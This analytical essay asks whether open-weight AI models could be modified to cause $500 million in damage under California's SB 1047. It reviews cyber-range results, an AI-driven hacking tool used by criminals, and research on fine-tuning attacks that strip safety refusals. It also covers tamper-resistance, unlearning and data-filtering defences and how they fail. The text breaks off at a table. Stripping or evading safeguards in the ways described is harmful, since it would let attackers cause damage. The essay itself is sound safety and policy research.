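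On December 1, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. At that price, $10 million would pay for nearly 60,000 runs, so the cost of running such a model is no obstacle to an attacker who can get one.

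AISI disabled the models' safeguards for these tests, which makes the results more relevant to malicious fine-tuning. Neither Astra model has public weights, but an attacker who removed the refusals from an equally skilled open-weight model would have something close to what AISI tested.

OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, reports that OpenAI puts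 GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level and that the models' behaviour on AISI's range supports this. The classification is a judgement about skill, not an estimate of how many real attacks would succeed or how much they would cost.

### From a solved range to a real victim

Zero Energy was still easier than a real attack in important ways. It had automated protection, but no security staff watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in defences because they worked badly in the simulation. AISI had also set up the network incorrectly, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise".

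Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But the result may also understate what AI can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI believes the models can probably do more than it saw.

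If a model solves a range such as Zero Energy, its developer can hardly claim that it lacks the skill for a serious attack. But nobody can work out from 12 successes in a simulation what share of real companies the model could successfully attack, or how much each would lose.

Some evidence about real victims comes from ARTEX, a free program that connects to a language model and uses it to plan and run computer break-ins. Its creator published it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. In November the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed hackers had been using it since at least August. In the fastest cases they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

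Most of the attempts with known outcomes failed. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes how a group that Microsoft links to China tried to enter more than 2,250 customer systems through the software supplier ConnectWise. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 successes, or about 7 percent. A Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and breached at least nine. Losses of $500 million would require an average of about $3.1 million per victim in the ConnectWise campaign, or about $56 million for each of the nine organisations. The reports on the FBI's warning give no estimate of the victims' losses, and spies may copy data without doing much immediate damage.

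The victims' defences affected these outcomes. Attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. In France, hackers who had previously targeted supermarkets attacked refrigeration at the national blood service, but staff quickly noticed and corrected the rising temperatures, so the attack had no serious consequences.

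The losses also depend on who operates the model. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. Anthropic has studied how attackers misuse its models, and it expects the software attackers build around a model to become the best sign of how dangerous those attackers are. A program like ARTEX gives that software to anyone who downloads it. Stealing $500 million also requires other skills, such as moving the money before anyone freezes it, which North Korea's hackers have practised for years. A saboteur who only wants to destroy things doesn't need those skills.

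None of these campaigns has a documented link to modified weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, their low cost and a lack of visible guardrails when attackers presented the work as security testing. An attacker who can already use a model this way has no reason to pay for fine-tuning. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes hackers more than doubling their attacks using DeepSeek, but it mentions no modified weights and gives no loss figure.

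The public record on these campaigns therefore contains no case in which criminals used a modified open-weight model to cause a loss of known size, let alone one of $500 million. This is only weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because someone running a private copy leaves no logs with the developer, and investigators who recover the attack software may never see the weights.

### One theft or fifty thousand frauds

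One theft of $500 million causes the same total loss as 50,000 frauds of $10,000 each. A modified model might be more useful for the frauds, because deceiving each victim is easier than robbing a bank, and the attacker can repeat a method that works. A separate question is whether the law would count the losses from these frauds together.

The June 2024 version of SB 1047, as set out by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, counted damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The final text also covered a series of cyberattacks. By contrast, SB 53, the successor that California enacted in 2025, sets the threshold for financial damage at $1 billion and requires the damage to come from a single incident.

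North Korea's thefts in 2025 show how much the wording matters. By early October, the analysis firm Elliptic had linked the country to more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency stolen that year. The Bybit hack accounted for $1.5 billion. More than thirty other hacks made up the rest, a little over $500 million, or about $15 million each. If a model had enabled all of them, only the Bybit hack would meet SB 53's threshold. Under the June wording, a court could have added up the smaller thefts, because one government directed them.

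Now suppose that thirty unrelated gangs had committed those thefts with the same modified model. The model would be the only connection between the incidents. The bill did not specify whether that would make them "related", though an open-weight release can create this situation.

A modified model could help to steal billions of dollars without causing a critical harm as the bill defined it. The bill's provision on cyberattacks covered only critical infrastructure, which might not include a cryptocurrency exchange and almost certainly would not include 50,000 private individuals. Such thefts could still have counted if the model had carried them out with limited human oversight. If a person had directed each step, prosecutors would have had to argue that the thefts were a grave harm to public safety, comparable to the other harms the bill listed.

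### Would the loss have happened anyway?

Even when the damage is large enough, the model must have caused or "materially enabled" it. The final text of SB 1047 did not define that phrase. It presumably excluded trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in an email that would have fooled the victim anyway, and included instructions without which the attack would have failed. Most real cases are likely to fall between these two.

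In the Binance case, for example, the hackers used an AI tool to reach two more devices, but the tool belonged to the victim, and nothing in Binance's account suggests that anyone had modified a model's weights. They might have reached those devices another way, since the FBI holds the same group responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from Bybit twenty months earlier.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the attack on French refrigerators, but he offered no evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). Security experts told Reuters that the attack looked easy, and the maker of many of the units said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software. Even if Bessent was right, the hackers might have been able to do the same without a model, in which case the model was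 not what made the attack possible.

A little arithmetic makes the issue clearer. Let p₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds with the modified model, and p₀ the chance that it succeeds with the best alternative. If the model never hinders the attacker, the probability that a successful attack would have failed without it is

> (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

The identity of the attacker can matter as much as the model. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model raises a skilled state group's chance of success from 40 to 50 percent. If the group succeeds, there is a 20 percent chance that the model made the difference. For a novice whose chance rises from 1 to 10 percent, the probability that the model made the difference in a successful attack is 90 percent.

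This creates a gap between risk and liability. For an attack that would cause $600 million in damage, the model adds $60 million of expected damage if the state group uses it and $54 million if the novice does. A developer deciding whether to release the model should worry about both almost equally. But civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, and by that standard the model made the difference only in the novice's case. The bill left room to read "materially enabled" as requiring either a decisive contribution or only a substantial one, and under the second reading a court could still find that the model had materially enabled the state group's attack.

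Nobody has good estimates of p₁ or p₀ for real attacks. Even AISI's most impressive result does not provide them, because AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Zhang notes that judging marginal risk requires an agreed baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Releasing a capable open-weight model also raises the baseline, p₀, for every later model, because attackers can fall back on the earlier one. If two developers released equally dangerous models a month apart, the second could argue much more easily that its model had made no difference.

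## Can safeguards be made to survive modification?

A developer could release a highly capable model and still keep the promise in SB 1047 if the model's refusals survived $10 million of fine-tuning. Twenty cents of fine-tuning is enough to remove ordinary refusals. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove, but other researchers have broken most of those they tested.

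### How little it takes to remove a refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked two leading models of the time, OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned each on a handful of harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Then they gave the models 330 new requests in categories that OpenAI or Meta prohibited, had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, and counted how many received the worst grade.

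Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised that share from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Llama was a little more resistant, with ten examples raising its share from 0.3 to 50 percent and fifty raising it to about 80 percent. An automatic grader makes mistakes, but too few to explain changes this large. The two companies had used thousands or millions of examples to make their models safe, so Qi and colleagues inferred that this training had changed the models only superficially.

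Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' refusals. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts may therefore make it less safe without knowing it. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have been responsible for that copy too.

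Newer models are no harder to modify. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model to which researchers had added defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, making about 7,500 attempts in all. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

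Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. A smaller set of tests on much larger models gave similar results, including 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

These scores include only attacks that left the model with at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This condition excludes attacks that remove a model's refusals but also damage it so badly that it is of little use to an attacker. When the search had no capability requirement, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro.

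A model with a high StrongREJECT score is not necessarily dangerous on the scale SB 1047 addresses. The smallest model in the comparison had 0.6 billion parameters and could hardly help anyone cause $500 million of damage, even if it complied with every harmful request.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. Each training step calculates the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. An attacker's fine-tuning works the same way, but with a loss that is lower for harmful answers. Before release, a developer can add terms to its own training loss that are meant to make the attacker's later steps less effective.

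One approach is to rehearse the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how badly the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy.
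3. Work out how to change the original so that the attack would do less damage.
4. Make that change while keeping the original good at harmless tasks.

With θ standing for the model's weights, the developer minimises

> λ₁ × (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The first loss, L_TR, is high when the attacked copy behaves harmfully. The second, L_retain, is high when the original predicts harmless text badly or processes it differently from before. The two λs balance safety against usefulness.

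The third step is difficult because a change to the original weights affects every step of the simulated attack. As a shortcut, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, calculates the gradient at the attacked copy, and applies it to the original.

The choice of L_TR also mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious choice, making the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to make that loss shoot up in the first few steps, after which the simulated attacker quickly recovered. For the version of TAR that protects dangerous knowledge, they therefore rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next words, which amounts to guessing. This eventually worked throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they rewarded the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

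"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested the TAR safeguard against as many as 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The paper assumed an attacker with "reasonable compute limits", such as 500 steps, and excluded anyone willing to use a significant fraction of the model's original training compute. SB 1047 had no such exclusion, and its limit was nearly a third of that compute.

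TAR did less well in TamperBench. It lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, from 0.88, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The difficulty is making a model resist tampering while keeping it useful. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves pointed out that a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise.

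### Scrambling harmful representations

RepNoise, another defence from 2024, trains a model's activations for harmful text to look like random noise. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces to represent the text it reads. If the activations for harmful text are well organised, an attacker who fine-tunes the model needs only small changes to turn them into harmful answers.

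Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the loss for this type of defence as

> L_align − β × L_h + α × R

Here L_align keeps the model safe and useful. L_h is the model's prediction loss on harmful answers, and subtracting it rewards the model for predicting them badly. In RepNoise, R measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. If the method works, the attacker's gradient contains little useful information, so fine-tuning makes slow progress.

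### Making harmful learning destroy the model

SEAM, a defence that its inventors call self-destructive, allows the attacker to make progress but tries to make that progress ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its central term as

> L_SD = cos(g_h, g_b)

where g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b is the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM pushes it towards −1. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to predict harmful answers badly.

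To see why this should work, suppose the attacker takes a small step of size η that lowers the harmful loss. The loss on harmless tasks then changes by about

> −η × (g_h · g_b)

If the gradients point in opposite directions, the product in brackets is negative and the whole expression is positive, so an attacker who makes the model more harmful also makes it worse at harmless tasks.

This calculation holds for a small step from the released weights. After a thousand steps, the weights are different, so both gradients have changed. SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other at the start, but nothing keeps them opposed once the attacker controls the training.

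RepNoise and TAR have already failed a milder test. Zloczower and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Xiangyu Qi and others repeated the original attacks with different random seeds, training software, schedules or data. These ordinary changes overturned the original conclusions. Kuo and colleagues found that some defences also fail without any further training.

### Fifteen defences and the attackers they assume

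An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can target either property. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by which property they target. Anchoring defences, such as TAR and RepNoise, are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences, such as SEAM, are meant to make the model lose its general ability as it becomes harmful.

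They also found that the fifteen defences rely on four basic loss functions, or templates. Each template contains an assumption about the attacker.

| Template | What the developer trains for | Assumption about the attack | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Low L_align(θ + δ) for the worst small disturbance δ | It stays within the range of disturbances used in training | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
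| Information removal | High L_h, and scrambled activations on harmful text | It has to work with the activations present at release | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | Good behaviour, or collapse, at θ′, the weights after a simulated attack | It resembles the simulated attack, which is short | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling | A link between harmful learning and loss of ability | It does not break the link | SEAM, SDD |

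KT-IPA combines two templates. LoX involves no extra training, but it is meant to provide the same kind of stability as the other robust-basin defences. CTRAP, SEAM and SDD are the self-destruction defences, and the rest are anchoring defences.

The table suggests that an attacker could defeat all fifteen defences by continuing to train the model. Enough steps should take the model outside the range of disturbances or simulated attacks that the developer prepared for. This is only a prediction, since a defence might happen to hold well outside that range.

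### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Zloczower and colleagues tested the prediction in May 2026 on six of the defences:

- Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations.
- VAA disturbs the weights, and pays most attention to the safety examples on which the model is doing worst.
- SAM-unlearning trains the model to forget harmful answers even under small changes to its weights.
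- Booster penalises the progress an attacker would make in one simulated step.
- CTRAP trains the model so that one simulated harmful step makes it respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.
- SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that unlearning this habit should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

The researchers added each of six defences to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then fine-tuned every defended model on the same 9,000 harmful requests and answers, passing through the set three times. They did this at each of three learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the four undefended models in the same way for comparison.

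At 21 points in each run, the researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT on 1,000 new requests and capability with 600 multiple-choice questions. They deliberately kept the attack simple and did not adapt it to any of the defences, so any failure would come from the length of the training rather than the attacker's ingenuity.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the 0–1 scale. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Three passes at the highest learning rate nearly erased the effect of the defences on Llama-3.1, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. On Llama-2 at that learning rate, the harmfulness of the model defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its capability score on the test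 questions also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537.

The defences were less uniformly useless than the count of 72 out of 72 suggests. A run counted even if harmfulness rose only slightly, and the smallest rise was 0.022. VAA also kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout the runs at every learning rate. But it made the model less capable. The defended Zephyr had a capability score of 0.425 before the attack, against 0.664 for the undefended model, and its score fell to 0.378 by the end of the run at the highest learning rate.

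In other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. With CTRAP on Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. Most attackers would probably accept that loss. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score expected from guessing. That attack arguably failed, although the developer would have had to release a weakened model to get this protection.

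In their experiment, Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and used a single set of harmful data. They did not test TAR, SEAM or any of the information-removal defences. They also point out that three passes is a limited budget, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack.

TamperBench fills some of these gaps. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied them to three models with 8 billion parameters. No defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.10, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

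### Rehearsing longer attacks

A more encouraging result came in June 2026. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, from a team at Tsinghua University and other institutions, introduced PATCHER, a look-ahead defence that can simulate longer attacks than TAR can. TAR has to simulate a new attack each time it updates the defended model, so long simulations quickly require too much computation. PATCHER simulates an attack once and reuses the result for many updates.

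It alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps, then subtracts the original weights from those of the copy. The difference, δ, records everything the attack changed. In the defence stage, it trains the original for 1,000 steps to minimise

> ½ × L(θ + δ) + ½ × L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The first half rewards the model for refusing even with the attack's changes added to its weights, and the second rewards it for refusing without them. The next round begins from the improved model, with a new simulated attack.

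Fifteen rounds require 4,500 steps of simulated attack, whereas simulating a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defensive updates would require 4.5 million steps. In the team's tests, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 hours with the two stages run in parallel, compared with one hour for ordinary refusal training.

The team's standard attack lasted 2,000 steps and used 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. The team then counted how often each model fully complied with harmful requests from three test sets. The table gives the percentages for ordinary refusal training, then for PATCHER.

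| Model | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 56.0 → 18.2 | 38.8 → 18.1 | 58.6 → 26.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 56.2 → 33.1 | 39.7 → 20.4 | 67.2 → 31.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 90.7 → 56.4 | 48.3 → 26.0 | 91.3 → 55.5 |

PATCHER achieved these substantial improvements without the loss of ability that made TAR unattractive. It also still outperformed the other defences when the team varied the length of the attack. But on the largest model, the attacker still succeeded more than half the time on two of the three test sets.

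PATCHER did worse when the attack differed from the one simulated in training. When the attacker used harmful examples from one other collection, the smallest model complied with 71.4 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 76.1 percent after ordinary refusal training. An ordinary change to the attacker's training settings raised PATCHER's average compliance rate across the three test sets from about 21 to 64 percent. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

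The measured improvement also depends on which AI model grades the answers. The percentages in the table come from a single AI judge. By its grades, PATCHER reduced average compliance on the smallest model by 59 percent compared with ordinary refusal training. When the team used four other AI judges, the reduction was only 22 to 27 percent. PATCHER still came first under every judge, so the improvement is probably real, but it may be much smaller than the table suggests.

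### The attacker chooses the budget

The developer of an open-weight model has to commit to a defence before release. The attacker can then examine the weights and decide how to train the model, on what data and for how long. A developer who learns of a successful attack can improve the next model, but cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

The developer gains little by training longer as well, because the attacker trains afterwards and can always continue past the point the developer prepared for. Failed attempts also set the attacker back little. If a self-destruction defence ruins his copy, he can start again from the original download.

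The mathematics behind PATCHER makes the problem visible. Let σ be the relative error in the direction of the defender's updates, compared with the direction that would best protect against the real attack. For small learning rates η, and when the real attack is at least as long as the simulated one, the team proved that

> σ ≤ η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

T_train is the length of the simulated attack, T_test is the length of the real one, and the other letters are constants that describe how sharply the losses change. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term, which is why PATCHER simulates longer attacks than earlier defences did. But both terms grow with T_test, which the attacker chooses. The result therefore gives a reason to expect protection against attacks about as long as the simulated one, but it becomes less informative as the real attack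 gets longer.

A defender can sometimes stay ahead even after committing to a defence before the attacker chooses a budget. In encryption, for example, adding a bit to the key takes the defender very little effort but doubles the work of an attacker who has to guess it. These experiments give no evidence that safeguards in a model's weights scale similarly. Lengthening PATCHER's simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but the gains diminished after that.

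A defence can therefore look excellent or useless depending on which attack its inventors test. In one TamperBench comparison, Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps on data that was only 2 percent harmful. Booster, with settings chosen to resist this weak attack, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defence tested kept any model below 0.82. Such defences could still be useful on a hosted service, where the developer can limit how much fine-tuning customers do, or against the accidental damage that fine-tuning on harmless data causes.

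Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of the field that found inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In tests by outsiders, the best defences had survived only several hundred.

### A dollar and ten million dollars

The attacks in these studies cost almost nothing. Zloczower and colleagues trained for three passes over 9,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 13.8 million tokens in total. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 6.6×10^17 FLOP. One rented H100 could do it in roughly half an hour, for about $1.40 at the November 2026 price. PATCHER's standard attack used less than a third as many examples.

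Ten million dollars would pay for the longer of these attacks about seven million times, or 70,000 times if each one cost a hundred times this estimate.

A sensible attacker would spend the money on more data, other methods, and specialists who study the defence for weaknesses, rather than repeat one attack 70,000 times or continue it for billions of steps. Training on the same examples eventually stops helping, and in the run with VAA on Qwen3 it made the model useless. TamperBench's search through 40 settings is a small example of varying the attack.

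The developer has to worry about the best result of the attacker's entire search, because small chances of success add up across many attempts just as they do across many separate attackers. A strong defence might defeat every attempt for the same reason, but the developer can't infer that from a test in which the attacker spent a dollar.

These studies also tested defences only on small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. PATCHER's results were worse on the 8-billion-parameter model than on the smallest one, but the models came from different families, so size may not be the reason.

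On this evidence, a developer could make a modest claim, such as that an attacker who uses the tested settings and spends about a dollar modifying a PATCHER-trained model of 1.5 billion parameters will get it to comply fully with about a fifth of harmful requests. SB 1047 would have required a defensible claim about a far larger model and an attacker with ten million times the budget.

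## Can a model be released without the dangerous knowledge?

Training on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals because the model had already learned the answers. If a model never learned them, ten examples can't supply the contents of a virology textbook, so the attacker needs more training and, above all, text that contains the answers.

Asking a model questions does not show whether it has lost a piece of knowledge or merely fails to use it, because the wrong answers look the same in both cases. Researchers therefore measure how quickly the model relearns it. A person who once spoke French relearns it much faster than a beginner learns it. Similarly, a model that recovers a whole subject after a few minutes of training had probably kept most of it.

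A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model (unlearning) or keep the material out of the training data (data filtering).

### Unlearning

An unlearning method needs text on the subject the model should forget and text on other subjects. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the unwanted subject, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. Normal training on the other text protects the rest of the model's abilities. Other methods work on the model's activations. RMU, a popular one, pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction and holds the activations for harmless text steady.

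Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how long the forgetting lasts. They tested versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to which researchers had applied nine different defences. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. To attack each model, they trained it on 1,020 of the questions, six at a time, and tested it on 255 others. They stopped when the model passed 60 percent or after 510 steps, and they tried several learning rates.

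The table gives the average number of steps each model needed to pass 60 percent. RepNoise and TAR are the defences described earlier, in versions meant to suppress knowledge. ELM is another unlearning method.

| Defence | Accuracy before the attack | Learning rate 1×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | Not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
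| RepNoise | 33% | Not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

At the lowest learning rate, three of these four defences withstood the attack. At five times that rate, RMU and RepNoise failed after 40 steps, or about 240 questions. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would have concluded that the defence worked, but an attacker can try every rate for well under a dollar.

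The undefended model in the bottom row started at 48 percent and also needed between 10 and 93 steps to reach the 60 percent target, so the test partly measures how fast a model improves at this particular quiz. At the highest rate, the attacker needed only 10 to 56 more steps against the nine defences than with no defence. A few hundred questions could not have taught the models the subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

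### Keeping the material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they first removed text on the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio covers.

The filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a simple text search flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, then determined which flagged documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set.

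The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside the relevant parts of biology. On the hazardous subject, they scored no better than chance when they judged each answer separately. They did better when they saw all four options at once, but some of that improvement was probably good guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio.

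The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. They reported that filtering held up more than ten times longer than the best methods applied after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that changes a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Filtering therefore has an advantage for developers who worry that honest customers might undo a model's safeguards by accident.

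Rosati and colleagues also attacked the strictest of these models. At their highest learning rate, its test score passed 60 percent after about 126 steps. At a third of that rate, it had reached only 48 percent after 510 steps. The faster attack took far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000, but Rosati and colleagues trained the model on questions from the test itself rather than on papers. About 750 test questions cannot replace the missing science, so much of the higher score probably came from the model learning the question writers' habits.

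A more serious problem is that 10,000 steps cost very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text. They also interpret the result less favourably than O'Brien and colleagues did, saying that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance. The experiment ended there, so it cannot show how longer training would have affected the models. Under either interpretation, it tested resistance only to attacks that cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands.

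### Does filtering get stronger in larger models?

Several teams followed up in 2026. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only the words and phrases did less damage to the models' ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability.

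They expressed the result as a compute slowdown. Their largest model with the finer filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

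These slowdowns measure the cost of training a model from scratch, but an attacker starts with a finished model already trained in English, chemistry and most of biology. He has to pay only for adding the missing knowledge, and the evidence on that cost is less encouraging.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models trained on protein sequences. They removed all viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on viral proteins until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size. This took about 4 to 5×10¹⁸ FLOP for a model with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24×10¹⁸ FLOP, or at most $79 of computing, for one with 3 billion. Because the larger model needed more compute, the team thought this requirement could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They concluded that filtering alone was not a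 robust safeguard and that developers might also need to control access to the models or the data.

In their November paper *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported a way to strengthen filtering, again using medicine as the unwanted subject. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had removed. This trained the model to be bad at medicine while it was still learning everything else. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one.

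| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and unlearning after training (RMU) | Filtering and suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

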